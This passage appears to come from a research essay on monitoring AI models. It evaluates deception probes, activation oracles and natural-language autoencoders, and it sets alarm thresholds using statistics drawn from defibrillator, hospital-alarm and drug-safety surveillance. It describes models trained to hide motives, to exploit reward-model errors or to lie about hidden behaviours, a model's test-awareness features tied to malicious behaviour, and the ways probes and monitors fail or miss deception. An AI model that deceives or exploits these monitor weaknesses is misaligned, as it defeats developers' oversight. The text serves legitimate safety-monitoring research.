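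An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model and won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while agents without NLAs won less than 3 percent, even when they had other tools for reading internals.

That is a real gain from a low base. If attempts were independent, about three in four sets of ten attempts would include at least one success, compared with at most one in four without NLAs. But every attempt ends in a report, and an auditor of a real model would not know which of the ten reports to believe. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the reward models behind them. When the agents could search the documents that had planted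 the motive, searching alone worked well and NLAs did not improve the results.

### Deception probes

A deception probe works like a misuse probe, except that its training examples contrast honesty with deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilds an influential version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Each training example combines an instruction to be honest or deceptive with the opening of a simple factual statement. The probe is trained to identify which instruction was given, using the activations at the last five tokens. In use, it averages its scores over an answer and compares the result with a threshold that 1 percent of ordinary answers exceed.

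The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at that threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, when it should have used the average score for each answer. With a correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

Most earlier evidence came from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Cooney and colleagues tested this probe and three other detectors on 31 downloadable models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They instructed each model to lie about trivia it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. This is encouraging, but a model that lies on instruction may differ internally from one that lies without being told to.

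The researchers therefore also trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One learned to assume that its user was a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A score of 0.5 is chance.

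| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained liars. This comparison favours text monitoring, because the researchers kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored a lie above an honest answer about 75 percent of the time, so its performance collapsed partly because its threshold no longer fitted the data.

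A probe that detects lies in one setting may have learned to detect something else that usually accompanies them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests to separate the two. In one, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets, then compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. In another, they made the false answer the more likely one, and in the third, they gave the model a character who privately believed the false answer. All eight published probes failed at least one test, and many strongly tracked whether the answer followed the instruction or how likely it was.

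The team trained its own probe on examples that included true answers that broke instructions. This probe passed all three, though the team had designed it with these failures in mind. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a related weakness in earlier results, where detectors often failed on types of lie they were not built for. This was particularly common when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie, which is when a developer has most reason to examine the model's internals.

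### Direct questions and lists of words

An activation oracle is a copy of a model trained to answer questions about the original's activations, such as whether the original is aware of being tested. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models on about a million examples. Training took 90 hours of processor time for a model with 70 billion parameters, while reinforcement learning for an NLA on a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 processors.

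Asking an oracle direct questions is convenient but can introduce errors. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simply rewording the questions shifted scores by up to 10 percent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up story about a memorable brand name. An oracle can also guess the answer from the question. It can even reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, which makes oracles hard to evaluate, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

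The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, needs neither labelled examples nor a second language model. For each layer ℓ, they estimated how a small change in the activation would affect the model's final layer, at that token and later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J_ℓ, which turns an activation h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

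scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into words, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax converts the results into probabilities. The highest-scoring words form a short list of those the activation tends to make the model produce at some point.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lists during alignment tests even when the output did not express them. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, and when the researchers removed the corresponding parts of the activations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. This is stronger evidence than a word on a list because it shows that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. But the standard lens covers only concepts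 that fit in one token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

### What a reading proves about intent

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for statements about the input, because statements about what the model was planning can't be checked against the text.

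Even an accurate reading can mislead. In one test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, so a system that searched them for that word would have raised an alarm. But the references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers concluded from this that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces the influence of internal features on an output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator and relied mainly on that earlier result.

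To measure how often a tool detects deception, developers need examples in which they know that a model is lying. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, so labelling an example requires establishing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore use only lies that some method already exposes, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some may have learned only to give a certain answer to a certain question.

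Role-play makes belief even harder to define. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may say the moon landing was a hoax, and a probe could reasonably track the beliefs of either the character or the assistant playing it. Von Klinski and colleagues count the statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, because the user reads the same falsehood either way.

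That reasoning suits device-style surveillance, in which the maker has to investigate a fault such as crumbling foam and the question of intent doesn't arise. Cooney and colleagues similarly consider it plausible that lie detectors can serve as one auditing tool among several, even if they pick up general misbehaviour instead of lying, but they judge confident claims about a model's beliefs to be well out of reach. A detector reading can therefore justify opening an investigation, but a report to a regulator that a model intended to deceive would need support from the model's behaviour, its training data or an experiment on its activations.

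### From all traffic to a single case

Text monitors can run continuously, as OpenAI's does, though the company describes the compute required as significant. Linear deception probes need far less compute, about as much as a misuse probe. They could also run on every exchange, but their error rates on models trained to lie are too high for any use beyond logging scores and choosing exchanges to examine.

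The Jacobian lens might also run continuously if developers restricted it to a few words. Computing the full list for one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, with 8,192 numbers per layer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, takes about 2.2 billion operations per token, or nearly 2 percent of the model's own computation. Scoring a single word takes little more computation than running a linear probe. The developer would first have to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, where "secretly" might appear on the list whenever someone plans a surprise party.

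NLAs are better suited to checking a sample of exchanges than to monitoring all of them. Anthropic has used them mainly in audits before release, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes and writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token would take roughly 500 times the computation of the original exchange. If a developer instead used an NLA on 50 tokens from one exchange in 10,000, and exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, this would add about 0.25 percent to the total computation. At ten million exchanges a day, the developer would sample 1,000 a day. The sample would include about ten cases a day of a state that occurs in 1 percent of exchanges, but only about one case every hundred days of a state that occurs in one in 100,000.

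A developer can also run oracles on samples, since a short answer takes much less compute than a 500-token description. The developer would need to keep the wording of the questions fixed to compare one week with the next. Because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results.

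Three methods belong in an investigation: editing a description to see whether the model's behaviour changes, tracing an answer through internal features, and searching for a hidden motive. Each takes many runs on a case that someone has already selected. Even within a selected case, reading every token with an NLA becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which part of a long agent session to read.

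## Setting the threshold for a single alarm

Every monitor described so far produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Makers of implanted defibrillators have faced the same choice and could later check whether they had chosen well.

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm through a wire called a lead and delivers a shock if the heart beats dangerously fast. If the lead breaks, it can produce rapid electrical signals that the device detects as a racing heart, and the patient gets painful, unnecessary shocks. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the most widely sold lead, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, broke and caused wrong shocks much more often than other leads, and it left the market in October 2007. For patients who already had one implanted, Medtronic developed the Lead Integrity Alert, a program that doctors could load onto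 the defibrillator without surgery.

### A defibrillator that checks its own wiring

Like a probe, the alert reads quantities inside the product instead of waiting for harm. Kella and Stambler (2021), in *Failure of Lead Integrity Alert to detect implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead-system failure*, and Aboud and Clair (2020), in *Lead Integrity Alert Triggered by T-wave Oversensing*, give its three conditions:

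- The lead's impedance (its resistance to current) falls or rises far from its usual level.
- Within three days, the device counts at least 30 gaps of less than 140 milliseconds between "beats". That would be over 420 beats a minute, so the cause is probably noise.
- The device records at least two short bursts in which the beats average less than 220 milliseconds apart.

The alert goes off when two of the three conditions hold within 60 days. The device sounds a 30-second tone immediately and then every four hours, according to Medtronic's manual for clinicians. It also waits longer before delivering a shock, requiring 30 fast beats out of 40 where an earlier setting might have required 18 out of 24.

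Swerdlow, Gunderson and colleagues (2008), in *Downloadable algorithm to reduce inappropriate shocks caused by fractures*, tested these rules on data from 15,970 patients with Fidelis leads, 121 of whom had a diagnosed fracture, and on 95 other leads that the manufacturer had examined and found broken. The alert gave at least three days' warning of an inappropriate shock in 76 percent of patients, compared with 55 percent for the best method that used impedance alone. Fractures caused 72 percent of its alarms, or 81 percent when combined with connector faults that also needed surgery. It gave one false alarm per 372 patient-years.

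The alert also reduced wrong shocks in practice, though by less than three days' warning for three in four patients might suggest. In *Downloadable Software Algorithm Reduces Inappropriate Shocks Caused by Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Lead Fractures* (2010), the same group compared 213 patients with the alert and 213 without it, all with confirmed fractures. Of those with the alert, 38 percent received wrong shocks, compared with 70 percent of those without it. A smaller study without the manufacturer's involvement, *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks*, found rates of 9 percent with an alert of this kind and 27 percent without one.

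Medtronic could measure how well its threshold worked because a surgeon can remove a suspect lead and an engineer can look for the break. This check is much better at confirming alarms than at finding missed breaks, because surgeons don't remove leads that seem fine. Kella and Stambler describe a 69-year-old man with dizzy spells and blackouts. His device had recorded 32 short gaps, but over five months rather than the threshold's three days, and one fast burst rather than two. His doctors suspected the lead but delayed surgery, partly because the alert had not gone off. Three weeks later, his heart stopped for nine seconds while he slept. He recovered after they implanted a new lead.

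Doctors can check an alarm about an implanted lead by removing the lead and examining it, but an AI developer has no equivalent check. A specialist who reads a flagged exchange can usually judge whether the request was dangerous, so misuse alarms can be labeled. But the specialist can't see what the user did next, and even the labels are in doubt for a probe that detects deception.

### How rare danger produces false alarms

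The share of alarms that are true, or positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate and on the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are dangerous. Suppose a service handles N exchanges, with base rate p, sensitivity Se and false positive rate F. The monitor raises N · p · Se true alarms and N · (1 − p) · F false ones. Dividing the true alarms by the total cancels N and gives

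PPV = p · Se / (p · Se + (1 − p) · F)

A monitor that flags 0.05 percent of exchanges, the rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment, would raise 5,000 alarms a day on a model with 10 million daily exchanges. If one exchange in a million is dangerous, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90 percent would catch nine of the ten dangerous exchanges each day. Its positive predictive value (PPV) would be 9 / 5,000, or 0.18 percent. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, but even if dangerous exchanges were ten times as common, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be true.

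Better sensitivity hardly helps, because catching all ten would only raise the PPV to 0.2 percent. For half the alarms to be true, there can be only nine false ones a day. Setting the PPV to one half in the formula gives

F = p · Se / (1 − p) ≈ 0.0000009

or about one in 1.1 million, some 550 times lower than the monitor's present rate. The table shows the PPV for other combinations, with sensitivity fixed at 90 percent.

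| False positive rate | 1 in 1,000,000 dangerous | 1 in 100,000 dangerous | 1 in 10,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.18% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.8% | 15% | 64% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 15% | 64% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,100,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

A second check on the alarms can move a service several rows down the table. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made independent errors, it would keep about 8 of the 9 true alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 4,991 false ones, for a PPV of about 76 percent. Real monitors won't do this well, because a second monitor is more likely to flag a harmless exchange if the first one did. The 0.05 percent in the example is also the rate after both stages of Anthropic's cascade, so it already includes the easy gains from a second stage.

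A good PPV in one setting also does not guarantee a good one in another. In Poole, Swerdlow and colleagues' *Clinical performance of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead monitoring diagnostics* (2022), Medtronic's lead alerts caught all 48 lead failures among 4,942 patients, but only 38.7 percent of the 124 alerts were lead failures, compared with 72 percent in 2008. The drop seems to come from more frequent false alarms rather than from better leads lowering the base rate. Over roughly 8,000 patient-years, true alarms came once per 166 patient-years, close to the rate of about one per 145 that the 2008 figures imply. Alarms without a lead failure came once per 105 patient-years, more than three times as often as false alarms in 2008. The most likely reason is that Poole and colleagues turned on every type of lead alert the devices offered, and each type adds false alarms.

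### What each error costs

False alarms and missed faults rarely do equal harm, so a threshold that makes half the alarms true is not necessarily a good one. Replacing a sound lead can injure the patient and, in rare cases, kill, according to a study summarised in Cardiovascular Business's *JACC: Algorithm detects ICD leads with fracture, connection problems*. Missing a broken one can result in repeated shocks or cardiac arrest. An AI developer similarly has to quantify the harm from a false alarm and from a missed fault.

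For Google's Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a harmless request that looks like an attack. They wanted almost no alarms on ordinary traffic but could accept an occasional alarm on a harmless question about security. However, the weight of 2 affected only how they scored the finished probes, because the data they used to set thresholds contained no harmless requests of this kind.

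These weights seem to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a missed attack. They do nothing of the kind, because they apply to rates, and the two rates cover very different numbers of exchanges. Let c_f be the cost of one false alarm and c_m the cost of one missed attack. The weights 50 and 5 minimise total cost when

c_m / c_f = (5 / 50) · (1 − p) / p

If one exchange in a million is dangerous, the ratio is about 100,000, so the weights suit a developer who would accept 100,000 false alarms to stop one attack. If one in a thousand is dangerous, the same weights imply a ratio of only 100. A developer that uses the weights without estimating its own base rate is therefore accepting a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks that it may not agree with.

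Google's researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, and changed it because the probes missed too many. Their results for the probe design they selected show how far the errors moved, in percent:

| Error | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7 | 8.6 |
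| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4 | 26.3 |
| Machine-written evasions missed | 69.6 | 42.5 |

In the running example, the change would raise false alarms from about 21,000 to 70,000 a day and catch 0.8 more short attacks out of ten, which is about 60,000 more false alarms for each extra attack caught. The change is well worth making if a missed attack could help someone build a weapon, but not if it would yield a phishing email that the user could have written anyway.

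The weight on each rate should also reflect how many exchanges of that kind the service receives. A developer whose customers are mostly security firms should therefore raise the weight on look-alikes well above 2 and include look-alikes in the data it uses to set the threshold, which would raise the threshold. A probe for biological weapons would need a lower threshold than one for spam.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single exchange. Suppose its probability of being dangerous is q, acting on it costs c if it is harmless, and acting prevents a loss of b if it is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile when q · b > (1 − q) · c, or

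q > c / (b + c)

If b is 100,000 times c, the developer should act on anything with more than about a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. An alarm that is true 0.18 percent of the time exceeds that chance by a factor of 180. The rule applies to the exchanges right at the threshold, which are less likely to be dangerous than the average alarm, but the margin is large. An alarm that is nearly always false can therefore justify withholding an answer, though it is a very poor reason to close someone's account.

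### When people stop listening

The analysis so far has given every false alarm the same weight. That assumption fails once people have to read the alarms. If each alarm takes three minutes to read, 5,000 alarms a day take 250 hours, the full working day of about 31 people. Each person would read about 160 alarms a day and find a true one every three or four days.

Hospitals have long experience of setting alarm thresholds. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for a month. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Trained nurses checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and found 88.8 percent of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, 93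 percent were for episodes too short to treat. Drew, Harris and colleagues also cite a 2010 death at another hospital, where nobody on the unit recalled hearing the low heart rate alarms that preceded the patient's cardiac arrest.

Frequent false alarms may make people slower to respond to later ones. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87 percent of alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on the general ward. The more such alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were, so the result is consistent with alarm fatigue but does not prove it. Interviews make the mechanism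 more believable. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described silencing an alarm that kept sounding for the same patient, and another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden drop in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

On that children's ward, one alarm in a hundred needed action, compared with about one in 550 in the running example. A reviewer working through a queue has some advantages over a nurse, since the alarms don't interrupt other work and software can put the highest scores first. A language model can also read every alarm before a person does, without getting tired, though it will have its own blind spots. But a person who has dismissed 500 alarms in a row has learned to expect the next one to be false, and that will probably affect how they read it.

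Poole and colleagues' result is encouraging by comparison. More than 60 percent of the alerts were not caused by lead failures, yet no patient had a lead replaced because of an alert unrelated to the leads. Doctors received only 124 alerts over about 8,000 patient-years and could examine each one before operating. A modest PPV is tolerable when alarms are few and a careful check does far less harm than the wrong action.

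Some unnecessary alarms are repeats. Drew and colleagues found that patients with a persistent irregular heart rhythm set off the same alarm over and over, and they recommended sounding it only when the rhythm starts or stops. A developer could likewise raise one alarm per session when an agent's long security task trips the probe hundreds of times.

### Reading on both sides of the line

A threshold stays justified only if someone keeps checking it. For exchanges that score above the threshold, this means having people label a random sample of alarms. The false positive rate is easy to estimate because nearly every alarm is false and nearly every exchange is harmless, so the rate is close to the share of exchanges that raise an alarm. The PPV is harder to estimate because true alarms are rare. A sample of 500 alarms from the running example would contain about one true alarm, and finding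 exactly one would be consistent with a PPV anywhere from almost zero to 1.1 percent. Labeling all 35,000 alarms from one week would find about 63 true ones and estimate the PPV to within about a quarter of its value.

Below the threshold, the monitor misses one dangerous exchange a day among nearly 10 million. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random every day would find a missed case about once in 27 years. It is far more efficient to divide the exchanges into bands by score and read more from the bands near the threshold. If half the missed cases lay among the 50,000 exchanges just below it, reading 1,000 of those a day would find one about every 100 days. To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer scales each band's findings back up:

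estimated sensitivity = T / (T + Σ_k N_k · m_k / n_k)

Here T is the number of true alarms, N_k is the number of exchanges in band k, n_k is the number of those exchanges that people read, and m_k is the number of the exchanges they read that turned out to be dangerous.

Sampling can still miss many dangerous exchanges in the lowest band. If people read 1,000 exchanges from it and find none, as many as 0.3 percent of the band could still be dangerous, or 30,000 a day. Developers therefore need other evidence about misses. They can run known attacks through the live system. If it catches 270 out of 300, its sensitivity to such attacks is 90 percent, give or take 3 or 4 points. This test doesn't cover attacks nobody has thought of, so for those developers depend on complaints and outside reports. Poole and colleagues asked doctors to report possible lead problems whether or not there had been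 an alert, which turned up 19 cases the alerts had missed. The alerts caught only 13.6 percent of leads that had come loose or pierced tissue, and reviewing alarms alone could not have revealed this weakness.

The labels need care too. Drew's nurses worked from written criteria for each type of alarm, and often checked one measurement against another. If the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but the patient's blood pressure had not fallen, the alarm was false. The nurses agreed with one another 95 percent of the time. Reviewers of AI exchanges can also work from written criteria, but they seldom have an independent measurement to check an alarm against.

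### After the model or its users change

Medtronic's manual says that the alert was for Fidelis leads and that no data existed on its performance with other leads. A probe's threshold is at least as specific to one model, and updating that model can make the threshold wrong.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the British medicines and devices regulator. It describes an AI system that read mammograms for breast screening. A routine update to the scanner's software subtly altered the images, and the share of women called back for further tests tripled, although the AI had not changed. The remedy was to recalibrate the AI's decision threshold for the new software version. Updating a model can likewise change how often a probe on that model raises an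 alarm, even if the probe stays the same, so the probe's threshold may also need recalibrating.

To recalibrate the alarm for a new model, the developer runs the text of a stored set of labelled exchanges through that model, because activations saved from the old one no longer apply. If the probe separates the two labelled groups less well than before, the developer refits it. The developer then chooses a new threshold, using the same weights for misses and false alarms, and should run the new monitor silently on live traffic before relying on it, as Anthropic did for a month with its cascade. Setting the threshold to flag the top 0.05 percent of scores would require no labels and keep the workload steady, but it would produce 5,000 alarms a day even if misuse had tripled.

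Changes in how people use a model can make a threshold unsuitable even if the model stays the same. Suppose security firms sign up and 1 percent of the traffic, or 100,000 exchanges a day, shifts from ordinary prompts to harmless security questions. At the error rates of Google's selected probe, that would add about 6,000 false alarms a day. Rotalinti and colleagues distinguish this drift in the inputs from changes in how common the outcome is and changes in what counts as the outcome. If danger becomes more common, the cost rule gives a lower threshold. If the developer changes its policy on what is dangerous, people have to relabel the stored examples before recalibrating.

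### Separate thresholds for separate actions

Kella and Stambler suggest that the defibrillator's software could warn doctors when only one of the three conditions holds. This would cause more false alarms, but the doctor could respond by checking the lead more often instead of operating. Clinics already sort alerts from heart devices by urgency. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* describes red alerts, such as a shock or an abrupt change in impedance, which require rapid action, and yellow alerts, which can usually wait.

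AI developers should do the same and set three thresholds for each hazard, one for blocking an answer, one for human review and one for recording the exchange. The recording threshold should be the lowest. Storing a score costs almost nothing, so the service in the running example might record the highest-scoring 1 percent of exchanges, or 100,000 a day, along with a random sample of the rest. Most would be harmless and nobody would read them individually, but they would supply the bands for sampling and the counts for detecting changes over time. Storing the text as well would reduce users' privacy somewhat, which is a reason to delete it after a fixed period.

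The threshold for human review depends on how many alarms people can read attentively. If each reviewer can read 160 a day, ten reviewers could read 1,600. The developer could give them the 1,400 alarms that a second monitor ranks highest and 200 drawn at random from both sides of the threshold. The random ones keep the error estimates unbiased, and including a few known attacks among them would show whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

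For weapons, blocking may well need a lower threshold than review, even though it affects the user directly. A wrongly blocked student has to rephrase a question or look elsewhere, whereas review takes up staff time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. Blocking also has to happen before the answer is complete, while review can wait until the next day. The service could therefore reasonably block all 5,000 flagged exchanges and have people read fewer than a third of them. In high-stakes medical conversations, refusing to answer could itself hurt someone who needs help, so a probe for these should have thresholds for review and the record but none for blocking.

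## Detecting a signal across many alarms

A threshold determines what happens to a single exchange. Finding out whether a model has a new or growing problem requires comparing thousands of exchanges. Drug and device safety teams have made such comparisons for decades, usually without knowing how many people use the product.

### Comparing reports with other reports

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) avoids the need for a count of users. It compares the share of a product's reports that concern one problem with the same share for other products. Suppose a public database collects complaints about AI models, and some users complain that a model deleted their files:

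| | Deleted files | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other models | 60 (c) | 9,940 (d) | 10,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 0.6% = 5

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) set the usual screening criteria: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if the problem were equally common in both rows. Here it is about 65, so the example passes easily.

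A test of the criteria on 15 new drugs in the British reporting database found 481 signals in three years. Of these, 70 percent were known side effects and 13 percent probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The other 17 percent, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The ratio is therefore a way to choose which reports to study first. The European Medicines Agency, which uses it to screen its own database, calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting", a name that does not imply the drug caused the effect.

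Screening many pairs of products and problems also produces signals by chance. With 20 models and 100 kinds of problem, there are 2,000 pairs. Even if all the models were equally safe, about 45 of those pairs would show an excess with a chi-squared of 4 or more. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which examines Japanese reports on a group of antibiotics, keeps the three older criteria and adds a correction for the number of pairs.

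A developer can do better by comparing complaints per conversation, because it knows how many conversations each model handled. Suppose the new model handled 20 million and the others 40 million. Users then complained about deleted files in 1.5 conversations per million in both groups, so the new model is no worse. The ratio was 5 only because the new model's users complained less overall, 50 times per million conversations compared with 250. The ratio can also miss a bad product, because a model that drew ten times as many complaints of every kind as its rivals would have a ratio of 1 for every problem.

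An outside body could do almost as well if developers disclosed how their users divide into groups. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether a group files more than its share of reports. If a group makes up 10 percent of users and files 17.5 percent of the reports, its share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users. Its members may just be more likely to report a harm. But if they file at most 25 percent more reports per harm than average, they suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user. On real data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method found groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data originally used to identify them.

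### Why daily checks need a different test

A developer that can compute an alarm rate every day will want to test it every day. When nothing has changed, a daily test at the 5 percent level gives a false signal on one day in 20, or about 18 times a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers systems in which one language model grades another's output. A standard test, repeated after every new grade without correction, raised a false alarm on 75 percent of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another.

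A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum chart. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this line of work to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page and applies it to changes in users, prompts and models. The chart keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the number of standard deviations by which day t's count exceeds its usual level, and k is a small allowance. On ordinary days the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. When the counts stay high, the total climbs, and a total above a limit h counts as a signal.

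With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart gives a false signal about once in 940 days if the daily counts are independent and roughly normal. It detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation in about ten days. A rule applied to each day's count separately, with the same rate of false signals, would take about 50 days to detect the same rise.

The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, counts events from the start of surveillance. If c events have occurred and μ would be normal, it computes

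LLR = (μ − c) + c · ln(c / μ)

whenever c is above μ. This is the logarithm of how much better the observed count fits the most favourable higher rate than the normal one. The safety team fixes a critical value in advance, so that the chance of any false signal during the whole period is 5 percent. A longer period requires a higher value. In Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, the value is 3.47 for a period in which one would expect 10 events and 4.32 for one with 1,000.

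The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pioneered this kind of surveillance with weekly vaccine data, and now monitors all new childhood vaccines with MaxSPRT. In its basic form, the test can give a signal after a single event if that event comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring a minimum of three to six events before a signal, which allows a lower critical value later on. When the true risk has doubled and surveillance runs until 20 expected events, requiring three events raises the chance of detection from 92.1 to 93.6 percent and slightly shortens the average time to a signal.

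They also argue that speed matters more here than in a clinical trial. A late result in a trial affects a few hundred volunteers, whereas a late signal about a product on sale affects everyone who uses it in the meantime. In a separate comparison, Silva and Kulldorff concluded that safety teams should obtain data as often as possible and test them as soon as they arrive. A developer with hourly logs is limited in practice by how fast people can confirm alarms.

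### The Mynx study

Doctors can open a blocked heart artery by threading a tube up from the groin, and the Mynx is a device for closing the hole this leaves in the leg artery. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) used surveillance software called DELTA to compare the Mynx with other closure devices in a national registry of heart procedures.

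The study covered 73,124 patients who received a Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013. For each of them, the software searched for a patient who had received another device within six months and had a similar estimated chance of receiving a Mynx, given 15 characteristics such as age, diabetes and kidney function. Every three months it repeated the matching and compared the complication rates, using wider confidence intervals to account for the repeated comparisons.

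Of the Mynx patients, 1.2 percent had a vascular complication such as bleeding, compared with 0.8 percent of the others. The relative risk was 1.59 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.42 to 1.78). The first alerts came within 12 months, and the researchers confirmed all of them in 48,992 later patients.

No single hospital was likely to find this. *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, a follow-up by Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, added earlier cases, for a total of 109,857 Mynx patients at 1,479 centres, or an average of 74 per centre over more than four years. At the rates in that study, an average centre would have had about 0.9 complications with the Mynx and 0.5 with the alternatives.

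The earlier cases would have brought the main alert forward by 12 months. Majithia and colleagues estimate that recalling the device at that point might have prevented between 952 and 1,035 complications. That estimate seems too high because it counts every complication among the roughly 80,000 patients who later received a Mynx, about 1.2 percent of them. About 0.73 percent would still have had a complication with another device, so the number prevented would be closer to 400.

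Unlike voluntary reports, the study had a count of everyone exposed and a fair comparison group. An AI developer already has the count. For the comparison, it could match exchanges on a new model with exchanges on the old one by customer, language, length and type of task. It could also assign users to the two versions at random, which balances even the characteristics that nobody recorded. Resnic and colleagues could not randomly assign patients, so a difference in where doctors punctured the artery, for example, might explain part of their result.

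### Counting alarms and counting confirmed cases

In the running example, a service with 10 million exchanges a day raises 5,000 alarms a day, of which 9 are true. If alarms occur independently, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 71. A day with 5,250 alarms is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 13 years.

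Real alarms cluster, because one person may try an attack several times. If they came in groups of four, the standard deviation would double to 141, and the same rise would be only 1.8 standard deviations. A developer should therefore estimate the standard deviation from its own past counts, or count only one alarm per account.

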